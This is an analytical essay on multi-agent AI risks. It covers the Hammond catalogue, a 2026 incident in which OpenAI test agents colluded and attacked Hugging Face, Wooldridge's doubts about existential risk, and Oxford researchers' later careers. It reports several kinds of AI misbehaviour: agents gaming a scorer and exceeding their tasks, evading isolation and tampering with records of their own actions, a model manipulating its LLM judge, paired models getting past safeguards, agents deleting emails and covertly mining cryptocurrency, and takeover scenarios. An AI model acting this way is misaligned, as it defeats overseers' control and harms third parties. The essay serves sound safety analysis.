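*Information asymmetries* arise when one agent knows something that another doesn't. Agents with the same goal may lack the time to share what they know. Agents with different goals have a reason to hide it, and the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars shows how this hurts both sides. Suppose a sound car is worth 6,000 to its owner and 8,000 to a buyer, a faulty one is worth 2,000 to the buyer, and half of all cars are faulty. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 5,000, the average value of a car to the buyer. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, although a sale at 7,000 would benefit both parties. Making the agents more intelligent doesn't remove this problem, because the buyer still has no reason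 to believe the seller. In a simulated market, an agent trained to maximise its profit learned that it could gain by manipulating a financial benchmark that others relied on.

*Network effects* depend on how agents are connected. If every agent that receives a harmful instruction passes it to one new agent at each step, the number affected doubles every step and reaches about a million after 20. Researchers found this kind of growth in simulated networks of up to a million agents, starting from a single doctored image. Networks can also fail because their members are too similar. Thousands of apparently separate agents running on the same underlying model share its faults and may all make the same mistake at once.

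*Selection pressures* determine which kinds of agent survive training and the market. Agents rewarded for beating others may become more aggressive than agents rewarded for their own results. Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating at rates of about 80–90%. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%.

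*Destabilising dynamics* occur when agents keep adjusting to one another. A single Q-learning agent will find an optimal policy under modest conditions, but several with different interests can cycle through policies without ever settling. The best-known real case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse but didn't start it.

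The *commitment and trust* factor covers deals that fail because agents can't commit to keeping them, as well as the danger that agents will use binding commitments to make credible threats. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because the system would have been hard to stop, but this also meant that a false alarm could have been catastrophic.

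*Emergent agency* means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony reliably builds mounds, although a single termite can't build one and probably doesn't plan to. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, even though each one only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

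*Multi-agent security* covers attacks that need several agents and attacks on the connections between them. Jones and others combined a capable language model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has fewer restrictions. On one kind of malicious programming task, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Testing the two models separately would have revealed little of this risk.

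### The three experiments

Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiments where they could find no historical case or published result. Some of the case studies came from a 2023 hackathon, which helps explain why the models were already old when the results appeared.

Motwani's experiment tested miscoordination. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which a driver moves right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which the driver moves left. Another model described simulated scenes of a two-lane road in words, and the two fine-tuned models each chose a move as an ambulance came up behind them. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models did so in two (5%).

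The clash is the same as the one between robots that keep left and robots that keep right in a corridor. The failure rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen on a road, because cars in one country normally follow the same rules. The comparison also has no control with two models trained on the same country's rules, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the clash and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

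The second experiment followed news articles through a chain of rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as a humorous style or a style for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

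A small loss at each rewrite is enough to produce this drop. If each rewrite loses 6% of the remaining correct answers, eight rewrites reduce the share of correct answers from 96% to about 59%. A wrong answer may mean only that a rewrite left the fact out, so the experiment doesn't distinguish lost information from false information. It also didn't measure bias, although the case study's title mentions it. A single model rewriting the same article eight times would presumably cause the same damage, so this is a doubtful example of a risk that requires several agents.

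The third experiment tested whether a model might attack its supervisor without being told to, because many proposals for keeping AI safe use one model to supervise another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned a way of manipulating language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10.

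When told that another language model would do the scoring, the model manipulated the scorer in about 4% of cases and received 1,000. When told that a person would do the scoring, it never tried to. When asked for the lowest possible score, which the documents hadn't covered, it adapted the trick and received −1,000. The researchers also trained the model by reinforcement learning with the scorer's output as its reward, and the attempts quickly became more frequent.

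"Unprompted" is accurate only in a narrow sense, because the researchers had put the idea into the training documents. The result is still worrying because models learn from public text that discusses many such tricks. The reinforcement learning result matters most because it shows that training with an imperfect supervisor can teach a model to attack that supervisor.

### What they recommended

Hammond and colleagues ask developers to test agents in groups. To their knowledge, developers in early 2025 ran security tests only on individual systems. Group tests would check whether agents can jointly get past safeguards that stop each one alone, and how an agent behaves with unfamiliar or hostile partners. Rival companies would sometimes have to test their agents together, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. The researchers therefore suggest governments could help through their AI safety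 institutes.

They propose technical measures such as secure protocols for communication between agents, and ways for agents to reward one another for cooperating. In February 2025 they thought that neither these reward methods nor opponent shaping had really been transferred to language models. The Gemma experiments on opponent shaping came later that year.

For governments, they suggest identifiers that show which agent did what, and records of which AI systems depend on which others. Financial markets already use automatic circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far, and something similar could interrupt other systems of fast-moving agents. Liability law also has two gaps. A court may find nobody responsible if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected what an agent did, and it has to divide responsibility among the owners if several agents caused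 the harm together.

Some remedies work against each other. Using different underlying models protects a network against shared faults, but in the ALEM benchmark, teams of different models coordinated less well than teams of identical ones. A good communication channel prevents miscoordination but makes collusion easier. Dafoe and colleagues had raised a general form of this objection about cooperative skills. A designer therefore has to decide which failure is more dangerous in a given system.

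### How much of this was conjecture in 2025?

The catalogue contains 13 case studies. Seven are published experiments, three are the researchers' own experiments, and three are historical events: the German petrol prices, the flash crash and automated military systems. None of the historical cases involved language models. In early 2025 there was therefore good evidence that simple programs can collude or destabilise a market, and laboratory evidence that language models overuse shared resources, spread harmful instructions and hide messages. There was hardly any evidence that advanced agents did these things in ordinary use. When it announced the work, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged.

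Emergent agency was the most speculative category. Hammond and colleagues write that they know of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and their chapter on it has no case study. Yet their overview lists two of the 13 cases under emergent agency: the petrol prices and the paired models that got past safeguards. The second is a weak example of a new agent arising from a group, because a person designed the combination and gave each model its part.

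The categories overlap, as the researchers admit. In their example, private information leads two parties into conflict, which escalates through feedback, and a lack of trust keeps them from ending it. Some overlap is harmless in a list meant to guide research. A greater weakness is that the seven factors are different kinds of thing. Private information is a cause, security is a field of work, and emergent agency looks more like a result.

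Five of the 13 case studies, including the flash crash, also fall outside the three failure modes. Hammond and colleagues explain that agents can do harm because they are incompetent or vulnerable, whatever their goals, and they discuss these failures under the risk factors instead. That is reasonable, but it means the three failure modes don't include every way that interacting agents can do harm.

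*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions the catalogue's seven factors but sorts multi-agent risks differently, into collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, harmful emergent behaviour and coordination failures. This list has no separate category for conflict between agents whose owners want different things, the problem cooperative AI was founded to study.

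Researchers also disagree about how hard collusion is to prevent. Eric Drexler, whom Hammond and colleagues cite, has argued that developers can avoid it fairly easily by limiting what agents may say to each other and by giving them different designs, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has tested whether safety schemes built on several models withstand collusion. They also don't rank the risks they describe or estimate how likely each one is, so a government with a limited budget would still have to work out which to study first.

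### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these then attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and two outside organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

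*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could remove confidential information from the text. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad course of events is well supported, but the finer numbers are estimates.

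Many of the agents had by mistake been given tasks that were impossible to solve. They shared an interest in getting a passing score anyway, and began looking together for a general way to cheat the automated scorer. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

The agents then divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. The attack, which began on 11 July, seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it went beyond their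 assigned tasks.

Of the three failure modes, this is clearly collusion, since the agents cooperated well and nobody wanted them to. In the textbook case, petrol stations that are supposed to compete each give up some sales to keep prices high. OpenAI's agents, however, were supposed to work separately, and one agent's success did not harm the others, so they had no rivalry to overcome. Hammond and colleagues briefly allow for this, noting that agents with matching interests may be "jointly misaligned", but most of their chapter on collusion is about markets and hidden messages.

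The incident also provides some of the missing evidence on emergent agency. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, which fits the definition of an emergent capability. The evidence for an emergent goal is weaker. The agents that risked their own scores seem to have put the group first, but a general way to cheat would have helped nearly all of them, and each could state what it was trying to achieve. The group assigned and delegated tasks and had rules about who could stop a piece of work, so it resembled a company more than a termite colony.

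Multi-agent security also fits, because many agents attacked one target. But in most cases Hammond and colleagues discuss under this heading, a hostile person or organisation controls the attackers. Here the attackers belonged to a company that was testing them and hadn't told them to attack anybody.

The incident casts most doubt on the catalogue's scope. Hammond and colleagues excluded alignment because it concerns single systems, but each agent that joined knowingly exceeded its task, which is an alignment failure. Better-aligned agents could have exchanged messages without attacking anyone, and an isolated agent equally willing to cheat would probably have achieved far less. The incident required both misalignment and interaction, so a safety programme that treats them as separate problems could miss the combination.

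The role of training is still unclear. The film-review experiment showed that rewards from an imperfect scorer can make attacks on the scorer more common, and something similar may have happened at OpenAI. METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether copies of a model colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If training did reinforce the misbehaviour, selection pressures would be among the causes.

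The attack came 17 months after the Foundation said that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it was a single event inside one company and the impossible tasks gave the agents an unusual reason to cheat. But it counts against relying on isolation, as Drexler's argument recommends, because OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed.

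### Would the proposed rules have helped?

A week after METR's findings, the Foundation published its proposals for governing groups of agents. They grew out of a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which brought together 40 experts according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action:

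- *Identify* agents, with standard IDs and registers of models.
- *Evaluate* how agents behave with other systems, in closed test environments.
- *Monitor* them continuously, with automatic containment that reacts as fast as they do.
- *Report* incidents before they spread.
- *Incentivise* responsible behaviour through liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

These proposals develop the 2025 recommendations, and others have made similar ones. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* also proposes registers, IDs and central incident reporting, and suggests maritime law as a model for international duties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise treats groups of agents as a distinct governance problem.

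IDs would probably have done little to prevent the July attack, because all the agents came from OpenAI. IDs are most useful when agents from different owners interact and somebody has to find out whose agent did what. They might have helped Hugging Face trace the attack.

Monitoring with automatic containment looks more relevant. The agents exchanged messages for more than two days before the attack began, so a system that noticed the first thousand messages could have stopped them in time. The system would have to be hard to deceive, though, and METR found that the agents extensively researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

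Evaluation carries its own risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation has long wanted developers to test several interacting agents in a closed environment, and repeats the call in *Cooperative AI and Governance*. But the July attack came out of a test that was supposed to be closed. A test designed to reveal collusion would bring capable agents together on purpose, so it would need stronger containment than developers' existing tests.

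The incident avoids the harder of the two legal gaps in liability because one company owned all the attacking agents, so a court would not have to divide the blame among several owners. It may also narrow the other gap, because a developer whose agents join forces against an outsider will find it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably have expected it.

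## Why is Michael Wooldridge sceptical of existential risk from AI?

Wooldridge helped found the study of interacting AI agents, but he doesn't share the alarm about where they might lead. In May 2026 he told the *Guardian* that a robot takeover wasn't among his top five worries. He was talking about *existential risk*, here meaning the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control away from it. He does expect AI to cause a serious disaster of another kind.

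### What he has said since 2020

Wooldridge's popular history *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) includes the heading "the singularity is bullshit", which Johnathan Bi asked him to defend in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (2025). The *singularity* is the idea that machines will reach human intelligence, use it to make themselves smarter, and escape human control. According to one reader's summary, Wooldridge argues that such forecasts rely on the growth of computer hardware, but that the limit is software, which develops much more slowly.

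In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject popular, Wooldridge told Fox News that he didn't "discount existential concerns" but would need a "genuinely plausible scenario" to take them really seriously. He didn't think it was enough that AI might be cleverer than people. He called the concerns speculative and thought the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine was a better reason to worry. That December, he told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario. In 2025, he told Bi that the singularity story was "deeply implausible".

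Wooldridge's tone about the technology has changed somewhat. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT felt like the AI people had been promised in films and books. In February 2026 he gave a prize lecture at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, titled *This is not the AI we were promised*. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he told the audience that the lecture wasn't a critique of AI, and he called today's systems both remarkable and "quite marvellously weird". He also ranked learning to deploy them safely among the most important technological challenges.

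Wooldridge puts the burden of proof on those who predict an AI takeover, and he does not prove that one is impossible. The strength of his case therefore depends largely on whether their answers since 2023 have met that burden.

### The disaster he does expect

According to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), Wooldridge predicts that the commercial rush to release AI products will end in a high-stakes failure, such as a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles or an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He compares such an event to the 1937 Hindenburg fire, after which the public lost trust in airships. He also fears that AI could lose public trust in the same way.

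The Hugging Face attack five months later was fairly close to his second example, except that the target was a software company instead of an airline. It wasn't the Hindenburg-style disaster he had described, because it didn't kill anybody or end interest in AI.

He blames the rush on competition between companies. In a *Guardian* interview excerpted in the newsletter *AI Expert Doesn't Worry About a Robot Takeover* (2026), he says a few very wealthy companies are pursuing AI while saying they are afraid of it, because they think that if they back down, "somebody else will" pursue it. The Swedish business site Realtid reports that he called this a classic prisoner's dilemma.

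Whether the label fits depends on how dangerous the companies think the race is. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back, and that any racing at all brings a probability $p$ of a disaster that costs both of them 10. With some invented values for profits, one company's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 2 | 0 − 10*p* |
| **Company races** | 3 − 10*p* | 1 − 10*p* |

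If $p$ is below 10%, the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $p$ is above 10%, the company races only if it expects its rival to race, which makes the game a stag hunt. The stag hunt fits the motive Wooldridge describes better, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would race even if it were certain that nobody else would.

Companies in a stag hunt could stop once each was able to check that the others had stopped, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma need enforced rules. Wooldridge's book *Life Lessons from Game Theory*, published on 21 May 2026, introduces general readers to *mechanism design*, the choice of rules for an encounter so that self-interested players produce a good result. The improved rule for sharing a charging dock is a small example of this.

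On the day of Wooldridge's lecture, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the same race could risk human extinction. Wooldridge does not go that far, for four main reasons.

### Language models are approximate tools

In 2023 Wooldridge said that ChatGPT had more in common with a pocket calculator than with a human mind. He told Evans that people imagine "a mind on the other side of the screen" when there is only a statistical algorithm, which doesn't think. In the 2026 lecture he contrasted language models, which mainly match patterns in huge amounts of data, with what he calls *algorithmic intelligence*, in which a computer works out precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems. According to the abstract of *This is not the AI we were promised* (Royal Society, 2026), the models can't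 tell what is true, contradict themselves, don't know the limits of their own abilities and are "comically suggestible".

These failings persist in fairly recent models, as GPT-5.2's useless signals to its own copy in the cat-and-dog game showed.

But a system that often fails can still do damage if it can try many times or run in many copies. An unreliable source of ideas also becomes useful once something reliable checks its output, as mathematicians can do with proofs. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who doubts most extinction scenarios, wrote in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026) that AI had recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics. Wooldridge himself suggested to Evans that one language model could write a text and another criticise it until they agreed on a factual statement.

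The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers once used an argument similar to the claim that nobody is "at home" in the machine. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls saying in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his objections from that time among the ones that first come to mind and already have well-known answers.

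Paul Christiano gave one such answer in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped to invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, has led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argued that developers train models to get high scores, and that the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of this depends on whether the models have minds. Systems trained this way differ from a pocket calculator because nobody rewards a calculator for finding new ways to reach a result.

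Wooldridge told Evans that nobody had to worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over", and that looking at how it works would show why. That was a sound judgement about a chatbot in 2023. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment, and PBS reported that some tried to delete records of their actions. They didn't take over anything outside the companies involved.

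All the statements by Wooldridge described here date from before that attack. The Science Media Centre, which supplies British journalists with expert comment, published reactions to it in *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* (2026). Wooldridge wasn't among the six people who replied, two of whom worked at Oxford, but some of the replies sound much like him. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London called the incident *specification gaming*, in which a system does what its task literally says but not what was intended. He said researchers had documented this for years and that it wasn't a case of an AI deciding to "go rogue". Andrew Soltan of Oxford stressed that the researchers had switched off the safeguards on purpose. The journalist Kamal Ahmed (2026) likewise thinks "going rogue" is a metaphor that adds to the confusion about faulty products.

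They have a point about the words, but it does little to answer Christiano, whose whole argument is that specification gaming could grow into something worse. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Those are large differences, and a single incident can't show whether they would remain with more capable agents.

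### They don't understand the physical world

Wooldridge also argues that language models are disembodied. They have no awareness of time or of the state of the world, and he likes to say they couldn't find the kitchen in a strange house.

It's less clear that an AI system would need to be able to find the kitchen to pose an existential risk. Christiano expects AI systems to have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Hacking and persuasion need only a network connection. Wooldridge seems to accept that AI could cause smaller disasters without a body, since software alone could carry out the breach of airline systems that he fears.

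Physical work can also be bought. Walsh describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to design 16 new viruses. They sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which posted the viruses back in test tubes. The project cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. People planned and ran the project, so it doesn't show that an AI system could do the same alone, but getting the laboratory work done wasn't an obstacle.

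Walsh's version of the argument seems better. He writes that intelligence isn't the same as power and that the world is full of friction. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. Walsh objects that the machine would need planning permission, and that interest groups would take it to court and activists would block its bulldozers. This resistance doesn't depend on what language models understand, so it could slow down even a system that understood the physical world perfectly. It would work less well against a system that concealed what it was doing.

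### The story comes from fiction

Wooldridge told Bi that the singularity story is the plot of many science fiction films, notably *Terminator*, and compared it to *Frankenstein*, in which a scientist creates life and loses control of it. He thinks such stories appeal to parents' almost primal fear that a child they have raised will turn on them. In *Ai: an ancient nightmare?* (2023), an article for *BBC History Magazine*, he traced fears about AI back over centuries. He also agreed with Bi that the idea's appeal is partly religious, like that of earlier predictions of the end of the world.

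This may well explain why the idea spreads, but people can believe something true for bad reasons. The argument works best against the image of a robot that hates people, because someone who expects that could easily overlook a program that breaks into a company's systems to find out how a test is scored.

In *Rogue AI is already here*, the researcher David Krueger (2026) answers the charge of science fiction with three incidents that occurred within three weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted emails in bulk while its owner repeatedly told it to stop, and a third secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. He calls this a pattern, but it's hard to say whether three incidents are many without knowing how many agents were running at the time. The deleted emails could equally illustrate Wooldridge's view that these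 tools are unreliable. The mining is more troubling, because the agent took resources that its task apparently didn't require and hid that it had done so.

There are now plenty of candidates for the plausible scenario Wooldridge asked for. Gowers mentions a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everybody and gives examples of each. Christiano spent the second of his three lectures on how a takeover could unfold. Walsh ranks five scenarios and considers the vaguest the least probable, namely that people can no more imagine what a superintelligence would do than a dog can imagine nuclear war. Walsh finds this claim annoying, and it would hardly satisfy Wooldridge either. It has some merit, because a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will win with, but the chess program has a record of winning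 and no AI system has a record of overpowering governments.

Wooldridge says serious people worry about existential risk because they multiply a very low probability by an enormous harm. Gowers, for example, calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. But several of the people who worry most don't think the probability is low. The estimates below come from Christiano's lectures, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026).

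| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | People lose control within a few decades, if companies race without any limits | "Way above 50%" |
| Paul Christiano | AI takes over, if companies build it in the fastest and easiest way | About 50% |

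These figures aren't comparable, because a takeover needn't kill everybody and two of the figures assume an unrestrained race. Christiano admits that neither a model nor similar past events can supply a number, so each figure is somebody's opinion. The figures don't refute Wooldridge, but they show that he and his critics disagree about the probability itself, and that his account of their reasoning leaves out the people who would be hardest to persuade.

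### Talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Wooldridge repeatedly complains that existential risk crowds out discussion of other AI risks. He would like people to discuss algorithmic bias, disinformation, and software that reads employees' emails, gives them constant feedback and perhaps decides whom to fire. He gave Evans the example of a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot about symptoms and gets bad advice. Responsible companies try to block such questions, but not every company is responsible, and he expects people to die as a result.

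There is some sign of the crowding-out he describes. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said in late 2026 that the "top priority in Congress" must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. But Wooldridge hasn't shown that concern about extinction has delayed any law against bias or unsafe medical advice, and some measures would address both kinds of risk. A requirement to report incidents, for example, would cover a chatbot that gave lethal advice as well as a swarm of agents that escaped.

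The complaint also depends on Wooldridge's other arguments, because it assumes that extinction is a remote possibility while the other harms are happening now. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. If he is right, a takeover is a present danger too. It deserves little attention, with or without this complaint, if Wooldridge's other arguments are right.

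### What does his own field contribute?

Much of this is general scepticism that somebody from another field could share. In *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded in May 2023 to Hinton's first public warnings by objecting to "sci-fi dressed up as science" and asking people to concentrate on today's problems. Neither point depends on game theory. Any researcher of Wooldridge's age could also remember earlier AI booms and their exaggerated predictions. His argument about slow software now faces the reply that AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves AI, which Christiano expects to begin within a year or two.

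One of his reasons is related to his own field. According to Physics World's review of *The Road to Conscious Machines*, he thought that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a *theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires. He thought this might remain a fantasy for many years. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Language models often misjudged an unfamiliar partner in the coordination games, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well. Such agents may not need a full theory of mind to work well together.

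His research also fits poorly with his argument about minds. Rational verification predicts what programs will do from their goals and options, without requiring them to contemplate anything. One can likewise ask what a system trained to get high scores will do to get them, without deciding whether it has an inner life.

He was also early to see promise in groups of language models. In 2023 he told Evans that the idea of having them interact, not necessarily in human language, "really pushes my buttons". He was thinking of models working together to solve problems that one model couldn't solve alone. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, but they chose to work together to cheat their examiners.

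Wooldridge's most distinctive use of game theory is his account of the AI race, which explains why companies might not stop even if their systems became really dangerous. This makes the takeover argument harder to dismiss, because a common reassurance is that they would. Christiano puts the risk at about one half if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way, but he hopes for a much lower figure because he doesn't expect them to do that. If Wooldridge is right about the companies' incentives, good intentions aren't enough to support that hope. It also needs something like binding rules or a way for rivals to verify that the others have slowed down.

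## Where did the researchers go, and what remains at Oxford?

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all compete in the AI race that worries Wooldridge, and all three have employed researchers who co-wrote the QMIX paper. Whiteson works for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, Foerster has worked for Meta, and Tabish Rashid joined Microsoft. But Whiteson kept his post at Oxford, and Foerster returned to one there.

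### Latent Logic and Waymo

In 2017 Whiteson and João Messias founded Latent Logic to commercialise their research on *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (12 December 2019) reported that Waymo had bought the company for an undisclosed price. Both founders joined Waymo, along with the chief executive, Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes, and key engineers, according to the University of Oxford's *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles*. The team stayed in Oxford as Waymo's first European engineering hub.

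Latent Logic simulated motorists, cyclists and pedestrians. Developers of self-driving cars need these simulations because recorded traffic can't react to what a test car does. If the car's software brakes a second earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind keeps to its old path and can hit the test car, although a real driver would probably have braked too. A simulated driver that has learned from many recordings can respond to the change.

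In December 2025, WhiRL's website still listed Whiteson as both a professor at Oxford and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK.

### Foerster between Meta and Oxford

As a student, Foerster interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to his University of Oxford profile. He then spent several years at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), now part of Meta, before returning to Oxford in 2021.

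Foerster later went back to Meta's FAIR lab without leaving Oxford. On his website in January 2026, he described himself as "50/50" between the two and told recruiters he was trying to give both his best shot. The university's announcements of BOLD, the laboratory he has directed since June 2026, don't mention his Meta post.

### Twelve careers

Rashid, who led the work on QMIX, completed his doctorate under Whiteson and joined Microsoft in 2022. In June 2024 he was a senior researcher there, working on agents that can play video games with people.

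Tim Rocktäschel, a former postdoctoral researcher at WhiRL, has worked at Facebook and DeepMind and teaches at University College London (UCL). He also founded Recursive Superintelligence, a London company aiming to build AI that can improve itself. StartupCafe's *„Febra” inteligenței artificiale*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company raised $500 million when it was four months old and had about 20 employees.

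Some co-authors from outside Oxford have moved too. Joelle Pineau, who worked with Foerster on measuring emergent communication, led Meta's AI research from 2023 and announced her departure in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Iain Dunning, head of AI at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, spoke in support of BOLD at its launch, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*. He appears to be the "I Dunning" who wrote two papers on Hanabi with Foerster.

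The last column of the table dates the latest evidence for each person's post.

| Person | Part in the research | Later or current posts | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimon Whiteson | Leader of WhiRL | Oxford and Waymo; joined BOLD | 2026 |
| Jakob Foerster | DIAL, COMA, LOLA | FAIR, then Oxford; director of BOLD | 2026 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Rational verification | Oxford; partner in the SOFAIR lab | 2026 |
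| João Messias | Co-founder of Latent Logic | Waymo | 2019 |
| Tabish Rashid | QMIX | Microsoft | 2024 |
| Tim Rocktäschel | WhiRL postdoc; Stable Opponent Shaping | UCL, BOLD and Recursive Superintelligence | 2026 |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Independent PPO | Oxford, on multi-agent security | 2025 |
| Alistair Letcher | Stable Opponent Shaping | Oxford, as Foerster's doctoral student | 2026 |
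| Lewis Hammond | Almanac, delegation games | Cooperative AI Foundation | 2025 |
| Zilin Wang | Doctoral student at WhiRL | Still there | 2026 |
| Joelle Pineau | Co-author at FAIR | Announced departure from Meta | 2025 |
| Iain Dunning | Apparently a Hanabi co-author | Hudson River Trading | 2026 |

Six of the 12 have at least part of a post at Oxford, but this is weak evidence about researchers in general. WhiRL's website lists seven postdoctoral researchers and 21 doctoral students, apparently past members, and only four of these 28 are in the table. Those missing include Yannis Assael, Greg Farquhar and Anuj Mahajan, who were first or joint first authors on DIAL, COMA and MAVEN. People who stay at a university are also easier to trace through its web pages, so the true share in industry could be much higher.

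### What moved with them?

The transfer to Waymo is the best documented, because Waymo bought a company, Latent Logic, along with its staff and technology. At the time of the sale, the university said that the team's expertise could help in areas "from simulation to behavior prediction and planning". The 2019 announcements describe only plans, so they don't show which of Latent Logic's methods Waymo later used.

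The Waymo announcements don't mention QMIX or COMA, although Whiteson had worked on both. Both methods assume that all the agents share one reward. Traffic involves many agents, but road users don't share a reward, and Waymo can't train other people's driving.

The zero-shot coordination research is closer to Waymo's problem. A car that practised only with copies of itself might learn habits that human drivers misread, as self-play agents do in Hanabi. FLAIR later built artificial Hanabi players from recorded human games for much the same reason that Latent Logic built artificial drivers. But the resemblance may be a coincidence, because imitation is an obvious way to get a human-like partner.

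Foerster developed the zero-shot coordination problem at FAIR, Meta's AI lab, according to his University of Oxford profile. His early work on Hanabi also involved Whiteson, who co-authored the *Bayesian Action Decoder* (2019), a method for the game. Within a few years, Foerster brought this research on human-AI coordination back to Oxford, more developed than when he left. His group there, FLAIR, then produced OvercookedV2 and the human-AI Hanabi challenge.

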